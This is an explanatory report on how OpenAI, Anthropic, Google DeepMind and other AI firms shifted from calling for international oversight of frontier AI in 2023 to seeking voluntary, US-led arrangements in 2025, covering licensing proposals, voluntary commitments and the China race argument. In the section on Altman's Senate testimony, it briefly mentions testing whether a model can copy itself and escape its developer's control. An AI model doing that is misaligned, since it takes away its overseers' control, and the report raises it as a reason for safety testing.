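# How frontier AI companies moved away from calls for international oversight in 2025

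## What international oversight of AI would involve, and who the parties are

In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for an international authority that could inspect the most capable AI systems (*Governance of superintelligence*, 2023). In March 2025, the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), asked the White House for a "purely voluntary" arrangement with the US government and relief from state AI laws.

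OpenAI was one of several frontier AI companies, meaning firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, whose public positions moved away from international oversight in 2025. In 2023, heads of leading companies supported government licences, outside audits and an international agency. In 2025, several of them talked instead about the race with China, replacing state laws with one federal rulebook, and testing by their own government. By late 2026, some were asking for international coordination again. How far these positions conflict depends on what each speaker meant by oversight, since the word covers very different arrangements. Broadly, international oversight is any check on AI developers by a body or an agreement that spans countries. It ranges from shared technical standards, the weakest form, to inspectors who can restrict what a company does, the strongest.

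### The nuclear inspector as a model

People who want an inspector for AI usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957. A country that has signed a full inspection agreement first declares how much nuclear material it holds, where it is, and what comes in and goes out. Inspectors then visit to compare each plant's books with the declaration, check that the material is physically there, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. If something is wrong, the agency's director reports to a board of 35 governments, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions.

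The IAEA cannot fine anyone or close a plant. It gathers information and reports it to governments, and it has the right to do so only because states accept the measures by agreement, as its *Safeguards explained* puts it. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders asked for a stronger authority that could itself limit how widely a company deployed a system.

In other respects the nuclear model fits AI awkwardly. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track a physical substance with known danger levels. According to the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*, their thresholds are 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly the amounts at which the possibility of a bomb can't be ruled out. An AI model is a file, and anyone who gets hold of it can copy it. The closest measurable equivalent is compute, the amount of calculation used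 to train a model, but it indicates danger much less reliably than a weight of plutonium does.

The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) accept inspection only of the material and sites they choose to offer. An AI agency that gave the leading powers the same exemption would have very little to inspect, because most frontier companies are American and their closest rivals are Chinese.

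The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a proposed model for AI oversight, has been of some use in limiting nuclear weapons despite its blind spots. A critic writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, was more pessimistic, arguing in June 2023 that if the alarm about AI is justified and an IAEA-style body is the answer, "we're already doomed". Until the 1990s, inspectors looked almost only at what states had declared, and Iraq's large undeclared weapons programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the agency's board approved a protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access in the countries that adopt it. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that there would be 15 to 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are still fewer than ten. It is hard to say how much of that is due to the inspectors.

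### Licences, audits, standards and voluntary tests

In AI oversight, inspection means that officials with a right of access directly examine the model, the computers and the security around them. In an audit, which is narrower, an outside party checks a company's records and practices against a written standard and reports how well they match. Such a standard might specify which dangerous capabilities a developer should test for and how.

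A standard is binding only if a law, a contract or a regulator makes it so. Companies can write their own standards, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned to do in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They modelled their plan on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine and expel its members, but much of its power comes from US law, which requires most brokers to join. An AI body that companies founded on their own would lack that legal backing unless Congress provided it.

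Under a licensing system, a developer needs the government's permission before it builds or releases a model above some threshold. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes a lighter approach for models with serious cyber capabilities, which he distinguishes from licensing. It involves confidential notice to a regulator, a risk assessment and staged access. His paper of November 2026 features in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

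Voluntary and mandatory testing can involve the same technical work, but they differ legally. In voluntary testing, the company decides whether to hand over the model, when, and for how long, and it can stop. Testing before release, called pre-deployment testing, can be voluntary or mandatory.

Preemption is a separate question of which government makes the rules. A federal law preempts state laws when it overrides them on the same subject. Congress could replace fifty sets of state rules with one strict federal regime, or with almost nothing. Preemption requires Congress to act, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote to OpenAI's request; the president cannot preempt state law simply by signing an order.

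### Four questions for any company statement

Since companies use "oversight" for nearly all of these arrangements, it helps to put the same four questions to each statement they make.

1. **Who would do the overseeing?** It could be the company, an industry body, a hired auditor, a national agency or an international organisation. Often it is a mixture. In the division of labour that Biometric Update describes, the UN provides a forum, standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments enforce obligations and independent evaluators verify compliance.
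2. **Does it bind?** A company may have a legal duty, or it may have made a promise that it can withdraw.
3. **What triggers it?** The trigger may be compute, or a dangerous capability that shows up in tests. Some proposals have no trigger at all, which makes it hard to say when anyone would have to do anything.
4. **What could the overseer do?** Powers run from asking for information to ordering a halt. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. As Biometric Update recounts, the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The Paris Call, a declaration that France and others signed in November 2026, is a much weaker case. It provides for pausing or stopping models, but Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* points out that no international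 authority in it could order a company to do so.

For example, a law that requires a national agency to test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would be domestic oversight, however strict. It would become international if other governments agreed to rely on the agency's results, or if several countries ran the same test under a common agreement.

A national law binds developers under the country's jurisdiction, but it does not apply to a laboratory abroad unless it also covers models sold in the country.

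The law applies to a model when the computation used to train it reaches a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each managing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about twelve days. A company can do this calculation before it starts training, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. But compute is a rough measure of danger, because better training methods may produce a risky model below the threshold, while a harmless model may land above it. A trigger based on capability targets the danger directly, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the law covers it.

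The example doesn't specify the overseer's powers, and two companies that both "support mandatory testing" could want very different laws on this point. If the agency may only publish its findings, a company can still release a model that did badly, but if it may block the release, the law works as a licensing requirement, even if it isn't called one.

Small changes to the answers produce the two positions OpenAI took. Making participation optional gives something that resembles the company's 2025 request. Giving the job to an international body, using a capability threshold as well as a compute threshold, and adding the power to restrict deployment gives something close to what its leaders described in 2023.

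### The companies and the governments

Six companies matter most.

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT; Sam Altman is its chief executive.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models under Dario Amodei, and in November 2026 it went public in what The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* calls the biggest initial offering in history.
- Google makes the Gemini models, largely through its research arm Google DeepMind.
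- Microsoft sells AI in its cloud and office software and is a major investor in OpenAI.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, has released many of its models for anyone to download.
- xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the Grok models.

On the government side, several bodies recur.

- The White House directs federal AI policy, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy gathered public comments for the AI Action Plan, the administration's policy plan of July 2025.
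- The US Department of Commerce runs the country's safety institute, a body that tests advanced models; since June 2025 its name has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- Congress alone can pass a preemption law, while the states go on writing AI laws of their own.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar testing in Britain, and had "Safety" in its name until February 2025.
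- The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act on the providers of general-purpose models.
- The United Nations has no authority over companies, though its Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments in November 2026 for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

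Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as US president between the two OpenAI statements, and US AI policy changed. Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for this policy. He also told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and, where the law allowed, to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy. The order has no provisions on testing models for danger or working with other countries.

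In February, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited comments on the plan by 15 March. Any company that responded knew which policy the plan had to serve. But the request listed about twenty possible topics, including risks, technical and safety standards, and "international collaboration", so a company that wanted to raise international oversight had an obvious place to do it.

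### Timeline, May 2023 to November 2026

- 22 May 2023: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI propose an international inspecting authority.
- 1–2 November 2023: Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI safety summit; the UK and US safety institutes follow.
- 20–23 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's AI order and signs Order 14179.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
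- 13 March 2025: OpenAI sends its comment on the AI Action Plan.
- June–July 2025: The US safety institute becomes CAISI, and the White House publishes the plan.
- November 2025: OpenAI recommends shared standards among laboratories and public oversight in proportion to capability, according to Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025).
- 16 December 2025: Trump's order on a national AI framework appears in print, as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
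- By early June 2026: Altman and OpenAI's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, call for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.
- 22 September 2026: Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission call for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, reports Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.
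- 23 September 2026: Altman and Amodei urge global cooperation at the UN, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: Trump and technology executives sign an accord that The Brussels Times describes as mainly self-regulation.
- 9 November 2026: Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call; the United States, China, Google and Meta do not, reports Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.
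- 30 November 2026: Amodei asks Congress to let the US government halt AI development temporarily, and Altman and Brockman argue for limits on superintelligence, according to The Business Times.

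## What the companies asked for in 2023 and 2024

### OpenAI's plan for superintelligence

OpenAI went furthest of the frontier companies. On 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a statement about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a loose term for systems that match people at most kinds of work. The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies of the time.

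The plan from OpenAI's leaders began with coordination among the leading projects, which they suggested could happen in two ways. Major governments could set up a single project for existing efforts to join, or developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with a new international organisation backing the agreement. They gave no figure for the limit and no way of measuring capability. Compute would be the simplest measure. If developers agreed that the largest training run could only double in size each year, and the largest today used 10²⁵ operations, the limit in five years would be about 3 × 10²⁶. But because training methods improve too, someone would have to keep tightening the limit.

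The international authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict deployment and set security requirements. The proposal suggested that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable, presumably because a large training run needs a lot of chips and electricity, which are hard to hide. It called for the authority to concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to individual countries.

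They expected to reach this in stages. Companies would first adopt parts of the future agency's rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then put them into effect. The plan is hard to hold anyone to because it has no dates and no condition for moving from one stage to the next. A company could believe in all of it and still offer only voluntary measures in any given year. Asking for a voluntary arrangement, as OpenAI did in 2025, doesn't by itself contradict the plan, but opposing a government's attempt to start the national stage would.

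In the statement, OpenAI also argued that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It exempted the systems of 2023, comparing their risks to those of other internet technologies. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, therefore needed no licence under this proposal, and the company could oppose one for it without contradicting itself. But the statement doesn't specify the threshold, so nobody outside OpenAI can use it to tell which later models had crossed that level.

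In its May 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence", OpenAI rejected the idea of stopping superintelligence altogether, because that would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. It also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for the most powerful systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to arrange this.

### Altman's requests to the Senate

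Six days earlier, on 16 May, Altman had made a more domestic set of requests to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would introduce if they were in charge. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush record whose exact wording may be slightly off, Altman asked for:

1. a new agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away;
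2. safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control, which a model would have to pass before release;
3. audits by independent experts who work for neither the company nor the agency.

Altman agreed when Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that the agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. He was more cautious in his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), which asked the government to "consider" combining licensing or registration with incentives to comply. Registration is much weaker than licensing because it only shows the government that a model exists. He also wanted developers to test models internally and with outsiders before release, and to publish the results.

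Altman again proposed rules that would not cover existing products. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for systems approaching AGI, and he told Senator Jon Ossoff that he did not want to slow down small companies, researchers or open-source developers. He said it would be easiest to set the threshold by compute, and that it could change as algorithms became more efficient. He would have preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, or to help create new biological agents.

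Altman was less definite about international bodies than he would be six days later. Senator Dick Durbin pointed out that a US agency would have no control over AI from abroad. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had already called for an international agency, replied that companies had their own reason to want global rules, because they would not want to train a separate model for each of 190 countries. Altman supported him and cited the IAEA as a precedent. He thought that the United States should act first, and that its power over the chip supply chain and the companies would let it set standards other countries would have to join.

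In May 2023, Altman was already open to both standards that spread through American leverage and an inspectorate that many countries run together. When Graham raised China, Altman said the answer "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", provided some set of controls had global effect. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) described his request as one for a "U.S. or global agency". In a newspaper op-ed of July 2024, he leaned towards the American-led approach.

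Not every business witness wanted a licensing agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM told Graham that she didn't think the country needed a new AI regulator, and argued for rules on particular uses of AI, enforced mainly by existing agencies. Durbin couldn't remember large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators he wanted sensible regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

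### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the others

In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible international bodies. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, and most of the others were academics. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023) presented the work on Google DeepMind's website. The paper was exploratory research rather than a company demand, and its authors did not claim to have found the most promising set of institutions.

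- **A Commission on Frontier AI** would gather experts to assess risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. There was little research on advanced AI for it to assess, and governments might try to shape its findings.
- **An Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. The authors compared it to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the IAEA, among others. They worried that AI would move faster than its standards and that countries might not join.
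- **A Frontier AI Collaborative** would widen access to advanced AI, as Gavi does for vaccines. In doing so it might also spread dangerous capabilities.
- **An AI Safety Project** would give leading researchers a shared pool of computing power and models, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN. It would need companies to hand over access to their models, and it could draw safety researchers away from the places where those models are built.

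Of these, only the Governance Organization would oversee anyone. Ho and colleagues described several degrees of monitoring. In the lightest form, countries would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO goes further and checks whether countries have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. The most intrusive form would be to find and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues mentioned this as a question that "some observers" had raised, but did not recommend it.

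The authority OpenAI proposed would inspect a developer's systems directly. Under the aviation model, the international body checks governments, and each government regulates its own airlines. An AI company in such a system would mostly deal with its home regulator, which is much easier for a company to accept.

Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the stronger versions would be hard to achieve. States might fear that inspectors would expose their secrets, or that rivals would cheat. Negotiations over verification were difficult for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed for the Biological Weapons Convention. To encourage countries to join, they suggested offering members access to AI technology or computing power. Members could also refuse AI imports from countries without certification, as states already refuse flights from countries without ICAO certification. They also noted that opponents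 of AI regulation were already making arguments about national competitiveness, and thought this pressure might grow as AI improved.

They estimated that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance fell about tenfold every two years, which is a problem for OpenAI's exemption. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later, and could fall below a fixed resource threshold. The capability threshold that OpenAI's leaders also allowed for would cover it only if a regulator tested small developers' models as well as large developers'.

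Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, wanted to build up international oversight gradually. *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023) reported in October that he wanted to start with a body like the IPCC. He told The Guardian that he would then like to see a CERN for AI safety, and "maybe" one day an equivalent of the IAEA that audits AI systems, though he thought none of these comparisons fitted AI directly. He also imagined that a model might one day go through 1,000 or 10,000 tests to earn a safety mark, like the Kitemark on British products. His request was much more tentative than OpenAI's, but he held to the principle for longer. In February 2025 he still insisted that rules had "to be international", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025).

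Anthropic's main international contribution came on 18 July 2023, when its co-founder Jack Clark spoke at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. Clark (2023), in *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, argued that governments could not leave AI development to private companies alone. Lederer (2023), in *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*, reported that he called developing ways to test AI systems for capabilities, misuse and safety flaws the most useful work at that point. According to the UN's account of the meeting, he said good evaluations would let governments hold companies to account and let companies earn trust.

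A treaty body would need such tests before it could enforce anything, so Clark's request was compatible with an inspectorate, but he did not ask for one. At the same meeting, UN Secretary-General Guterres was more direct, welcoming calls from some member states for a new UN body inspired by the IAEA, ICAO or the IPCC, according to Philippine News Agency's *UN holds first-ever talks on artificial intelligence*.

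Microsoft joined the calls for licensing in its *Governing AI* blueprint of May 2023, but Meta did not. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research was counterproductive and would strengthen the biggest companies. Meta also had a practical reason to dislike licensing. It had released Llama 2 as a downloadable model in July 2023, and an authority that can restrict deployment has little control over such a model once thousands of people have a copy.

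xAI, which Elon Musk launched the same month, is harder to separate from its owner. In March 2023 Musk had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. After a closed Senate meeting that September he told reporters that AI needed a referee. These were his personal views, and he didn't turn them into a worked-out proposal for an international body.

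### The voluntary commitments

Companies took the first step in OpenAI's sequence on 21 July 2023, when the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased models from theft. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies presented the promises as temporary, to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

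Chatham House, a London think tank, noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also volunteered to open their models to selected researchers for safety work, but said it was unclear how meaningful the offer was.

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It created no rules. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with the main companies that governments should have a role in testing the next generation of models before and after release. All six companies this report focuses on took part. Around the same time, the UK and the US set up safety institutes to do the tests, but neither institute could require companies to hand over their models.

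The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies, including the same six and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. Each framework would name the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. If a company couldn't stay below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. This was a strong promise, but each company chose its own level, ran most of the tests and decided whether it had passed.

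Governments also agreed in Seoul that day on a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, published in September 2024, described a possible next step in which the institutes could write common standards through their new international network. Most institutes would first have needed a wider mandate, which depended on political will.

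Set against the four questions from the previous section, the proposals and promises compare as follows.

| Proposal | Who would oversee? | Does it bind? | What triggers it? | What could the overseer do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | An international authority, after voluntary and national stages | Eventually | Capability, or resources such as compute | Inspect, require audits, restrict deployment |
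| Altman's Senate answers, May 2023 | A new US agency, with independent auditors | Yes | Preferably capability; compute is easier | Refuse or withdraw a licence |
| Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization, July 2023 | An international organisation | Only if countries adopt its standards or agree to monitoring | Advanced models that pose global risks | Set standards, possibly monitor compliance |
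| Clark, July 2023 | Governments, using better tests | Not specified | Not specified | Test models and hold companies to account |
| Hassabis in The Guardian, October 2023 | An expert panel first, perhaps an inspector later | Not specified | Not specified | Publish reports, perhaps audit one day |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The companies, with outside testers | No | Mostly models stronger than those of July 2023 | Test what the company makes available |
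| Bletchley testing agreement, November 2023 | National governments | No | Next-generation frontier models | Test models if the company cooperates |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Each company | No | A risk level that the company sets | The company promises to stop |

Among these entries, only OpenAI's plan and Altman's Senate answers clearly called for an outside body that could stop a company from releasing a model. Both depended on governments passing laws, and the companies were much less enthusiastic about some of the laws governments were writing.

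### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

The European Union was already drafting its AI Act when Altman testified. On 20 June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken it. The evidence was a paper OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022, about two months before it launched ChatGPT. Lawmakers were then considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have brought strict legal duties. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for the heaviest duties to fall on businesses that apply AI to risky tasks, rather than on companies that build the general models.

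The European Parliament's text of June 2023 did not class general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It placed lighter duties on developers of what it called foundation models, including risk assessments and disclosure about copyrighted training data. OpenAI's influence on this outcome is hard to determine, since larger companies wanted much the same thing.

OpenAI replied to TIME that policymakers had asked for its input, that the draft had changed a great deal since, and that the company supported the EU's aim of making AI safe. It also said it had backed the separate category for foundation models. But in May, two days after publishing the superintelligence statement, Altman had told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

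The 2022 paper is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it first looks. It predates the Senate hearing by eight months and concerned a model much less capable than any Altman later wanted to license. A company can consistently believe that GPT-3 needs little regulation and superintelligence needs a great deal. That belief is also very convenient for a company that sells GPT-3 and has not yet built superintelligence, because the rules it asks for would not yet restrict it.

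The lobbying over GPT-3 cannot show which of these motives mattered more. Companies' responses to laws aimed only at the most powerful models are better evidence. The final AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is partly such a law. It sets extra duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. That month, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill covering only the largest and most expensive models, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

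## The argument from competition with China

OpenAI's case against SB 1047 rested partly on American competitiveness and national security. Altman had published a fuller version of this concern in July 2024, and by early 2025 it was central to what the company asked of the US government. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whichever country leads in AI will hold decisive power over the others.
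2. The United States leads, but only narrowly.
3. Rules slow down the companies that obey them.
4. Chinese companies will not obey the same rules.
5. So rules on American companies help China.

No company set out the argument as a list of steps, and some steps got more support than others. To link AI to power, Altman cited Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever wins the AI race will rule the world. He also wrote that continued American leadership was "far from guaranteed", according to Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. Amodei feared that if the two countries had equally good AI, China could put more of it to military use and take a "commanding lead" in everything else. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) discusses this passage. Chris Lehane used Victorian traffic law as an example of the drawbacks of regulation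 in the foreword to OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), better known as the company's Economic Blueprint.

The companies offered less evidence for the claim that Chinese firms would ignore the rules than for any other part of their argument, and in 2025 they mostly assumed it. Amodei stated it openly in a September 2026 essay, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writing that "unpaced" projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead.

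Amodei's version also includes a condition missing from the list, that rules let China overtake American companies only if they delay those companies by more than their lead. A two-week safety test can't erase a seven-month lead, so the argument depends on how long the lead is and how much a given rule would delay companies.

### From Altman's op-ed to DeepSeek

In his Washington Post op-ed of 25 July 2024, Altman described a choice between a democratic future for AI, led by the United States and its allies, and an authoritarian one, and wrote that there was "no third option". He called for better security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on chip exports and foreign investment, and new ways for countries to agree on norms for AI.

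Altman still suggested an international body alongside his argument about competition with China. He recalled his earlier idea of an IAEA for AI, but added the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) as another possible model, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). The US government set up ICANN in 1998 to coordinate the internet's names and addresses. It doesn't inspect anyone's computers or decide what may run on them, so an ICANN for AI would have much weaker oversight powers than the authority OpenAI's leaders had described in 2023. Altman also wrote that the world would have to keep talking to China about safety. But the inspectorate was now one option among several, and his main request was for an American-led coalition.

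Some readers saw the argument about China as a sales pitch. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that Altman wanted to present the AI sector as a "national champion" that deserved subsidies. He may well be right, but the argument could still be correct, since a company can profit from a true claim.

In November 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed a compact among countries of the Western Hemisphere that could grow into a wider network of US allies. The resulting economic bloc would be large enough to compete with China's alliances on AI infrastructure. The proposal focused on cooperation in building AI and included little about oversight.

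The Economic Blueprint followed on 13 January 2025. OpenAI described AI as a "race America can and must win" and estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects. If the United States didn't attract the money, it would go to projects with Chinese backing. On safety, OpenAI asked the government to:

- develop alternatives to the "growing patchwork of state and international regulations" that could hurt American competitiveness;
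- lead a coalition of countries working towards shared safety standards;
- persuade other countries and international bodies to respect American standards;
- create a voluntary route for companies to test models with national security agencies, and exempt those that took part from state rules on the same risks.

The clearest change from 2023 was in OpenAI's position on international rules. Its leaders had wanted them as protection against superintelligence, but by 2025 the company counted them among the obstacles to American success. It still wanted shared standards, but with the United States in charge and no inspector.

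A week later, on 20 January, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers (CSIS, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*). In December, DeepSeek had reported training V3, the model underneath R1, for only $5.6 million, which challenged assumptions about what frontier AI needs, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). The figure covered the final training run but not earlier research and experiments. Investors still panicked, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment" (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*).

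R1 can't have caused OpenAI's change of position, because the op-ed and the Blueprint both came before it. But R1 made the claim that the lead was narrow much more believable. In its March proposals for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI named both "autocratic powers" and "layers of laws and bureaucracy" as threats to people's freedom to use AI.

### Lighter rules or tighter chip controls

Amodei, by contrast, thought the existing limits on chip sales to China were working and wanted stronger ones. In his essay of 29 January, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Building it would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, as 404 Media reported. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such systems. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies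 would have them, at least for a while. Amodei described DeepSeek's researchers as smart and curious, but "beholden to an authoritarian government", according to Windows Central.

OpenAI and Anthropic both believed that America's lead over China mattered enormously. OpenAI tried to protect it by seeking less burdensome rules, while Anthropic tried to lengthen it. A longer lead also leaves more time for safety work, and Amodei wrote in 2026 that democracies needed "breathing room" to slow down. Anthropic could therefore ask in March 2025 for both more government testing of models and tighter chip controls without contradicting itself.

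The two companies differed only in emphasis. Altman had also asked for clear export controls in his op-ed, and in the Blueprint OpenAI supported limits on exporting frontier models to hostile countries. It also wanted the federal government to lead national security tests that would be voluntary for companies. Neither company's approach needed an international body.

Chip controls are contested. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might speed up Chinese progress, because engineers with fewer chips learn to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek's real efficiency gains give this argument some support, but a shortage of chips can still hold a company back even as its engineers learn to economise. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relayed a report that Zhipu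 AI had delayed releases after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

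R1 came near the short end. Its score of 139.3 fell between those of OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024, at 136.6, and o1 of December 2024, at 142.7, which would put it no more than about four months behind. This placing is rough, because the scores for the OpenAI models come from a later edition of the index and the margins of error are a few points wide. Amodei gave a longer gap, saying that DeepSeek had come close to American models "7-10 months older", as quoted in Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, but he was describing V3. The lead was indeed narrow when OpenAI sent its requests to the White House in March.

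The gap between American and Chinese models then widened. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below o4-mini, which OpenAI had released in April. In September 2025, the US testing body CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model won on almost every test and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

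In its later reports, CAISI expressed such results in months. Its method assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI then rates each model on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

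CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and rated it at about 800, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months, mainly because DeepSeek had reported results from different tests. On the PUMaC mathematics contest, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both got 96%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. The private result is more informative because Chinese developers can't train for a test they haven't seen, but outsiders can't easily check it.

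CAISI has a political interest in how large the gap between American and Chinese models appears. When it published its DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". But Epoch AI, which is independent of the government, found gaps of similar length, and the 2026 results aren't always favorable to American companies. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), matched an American model from the previous December. In cybersecurity, it matched one from February, only four months older.

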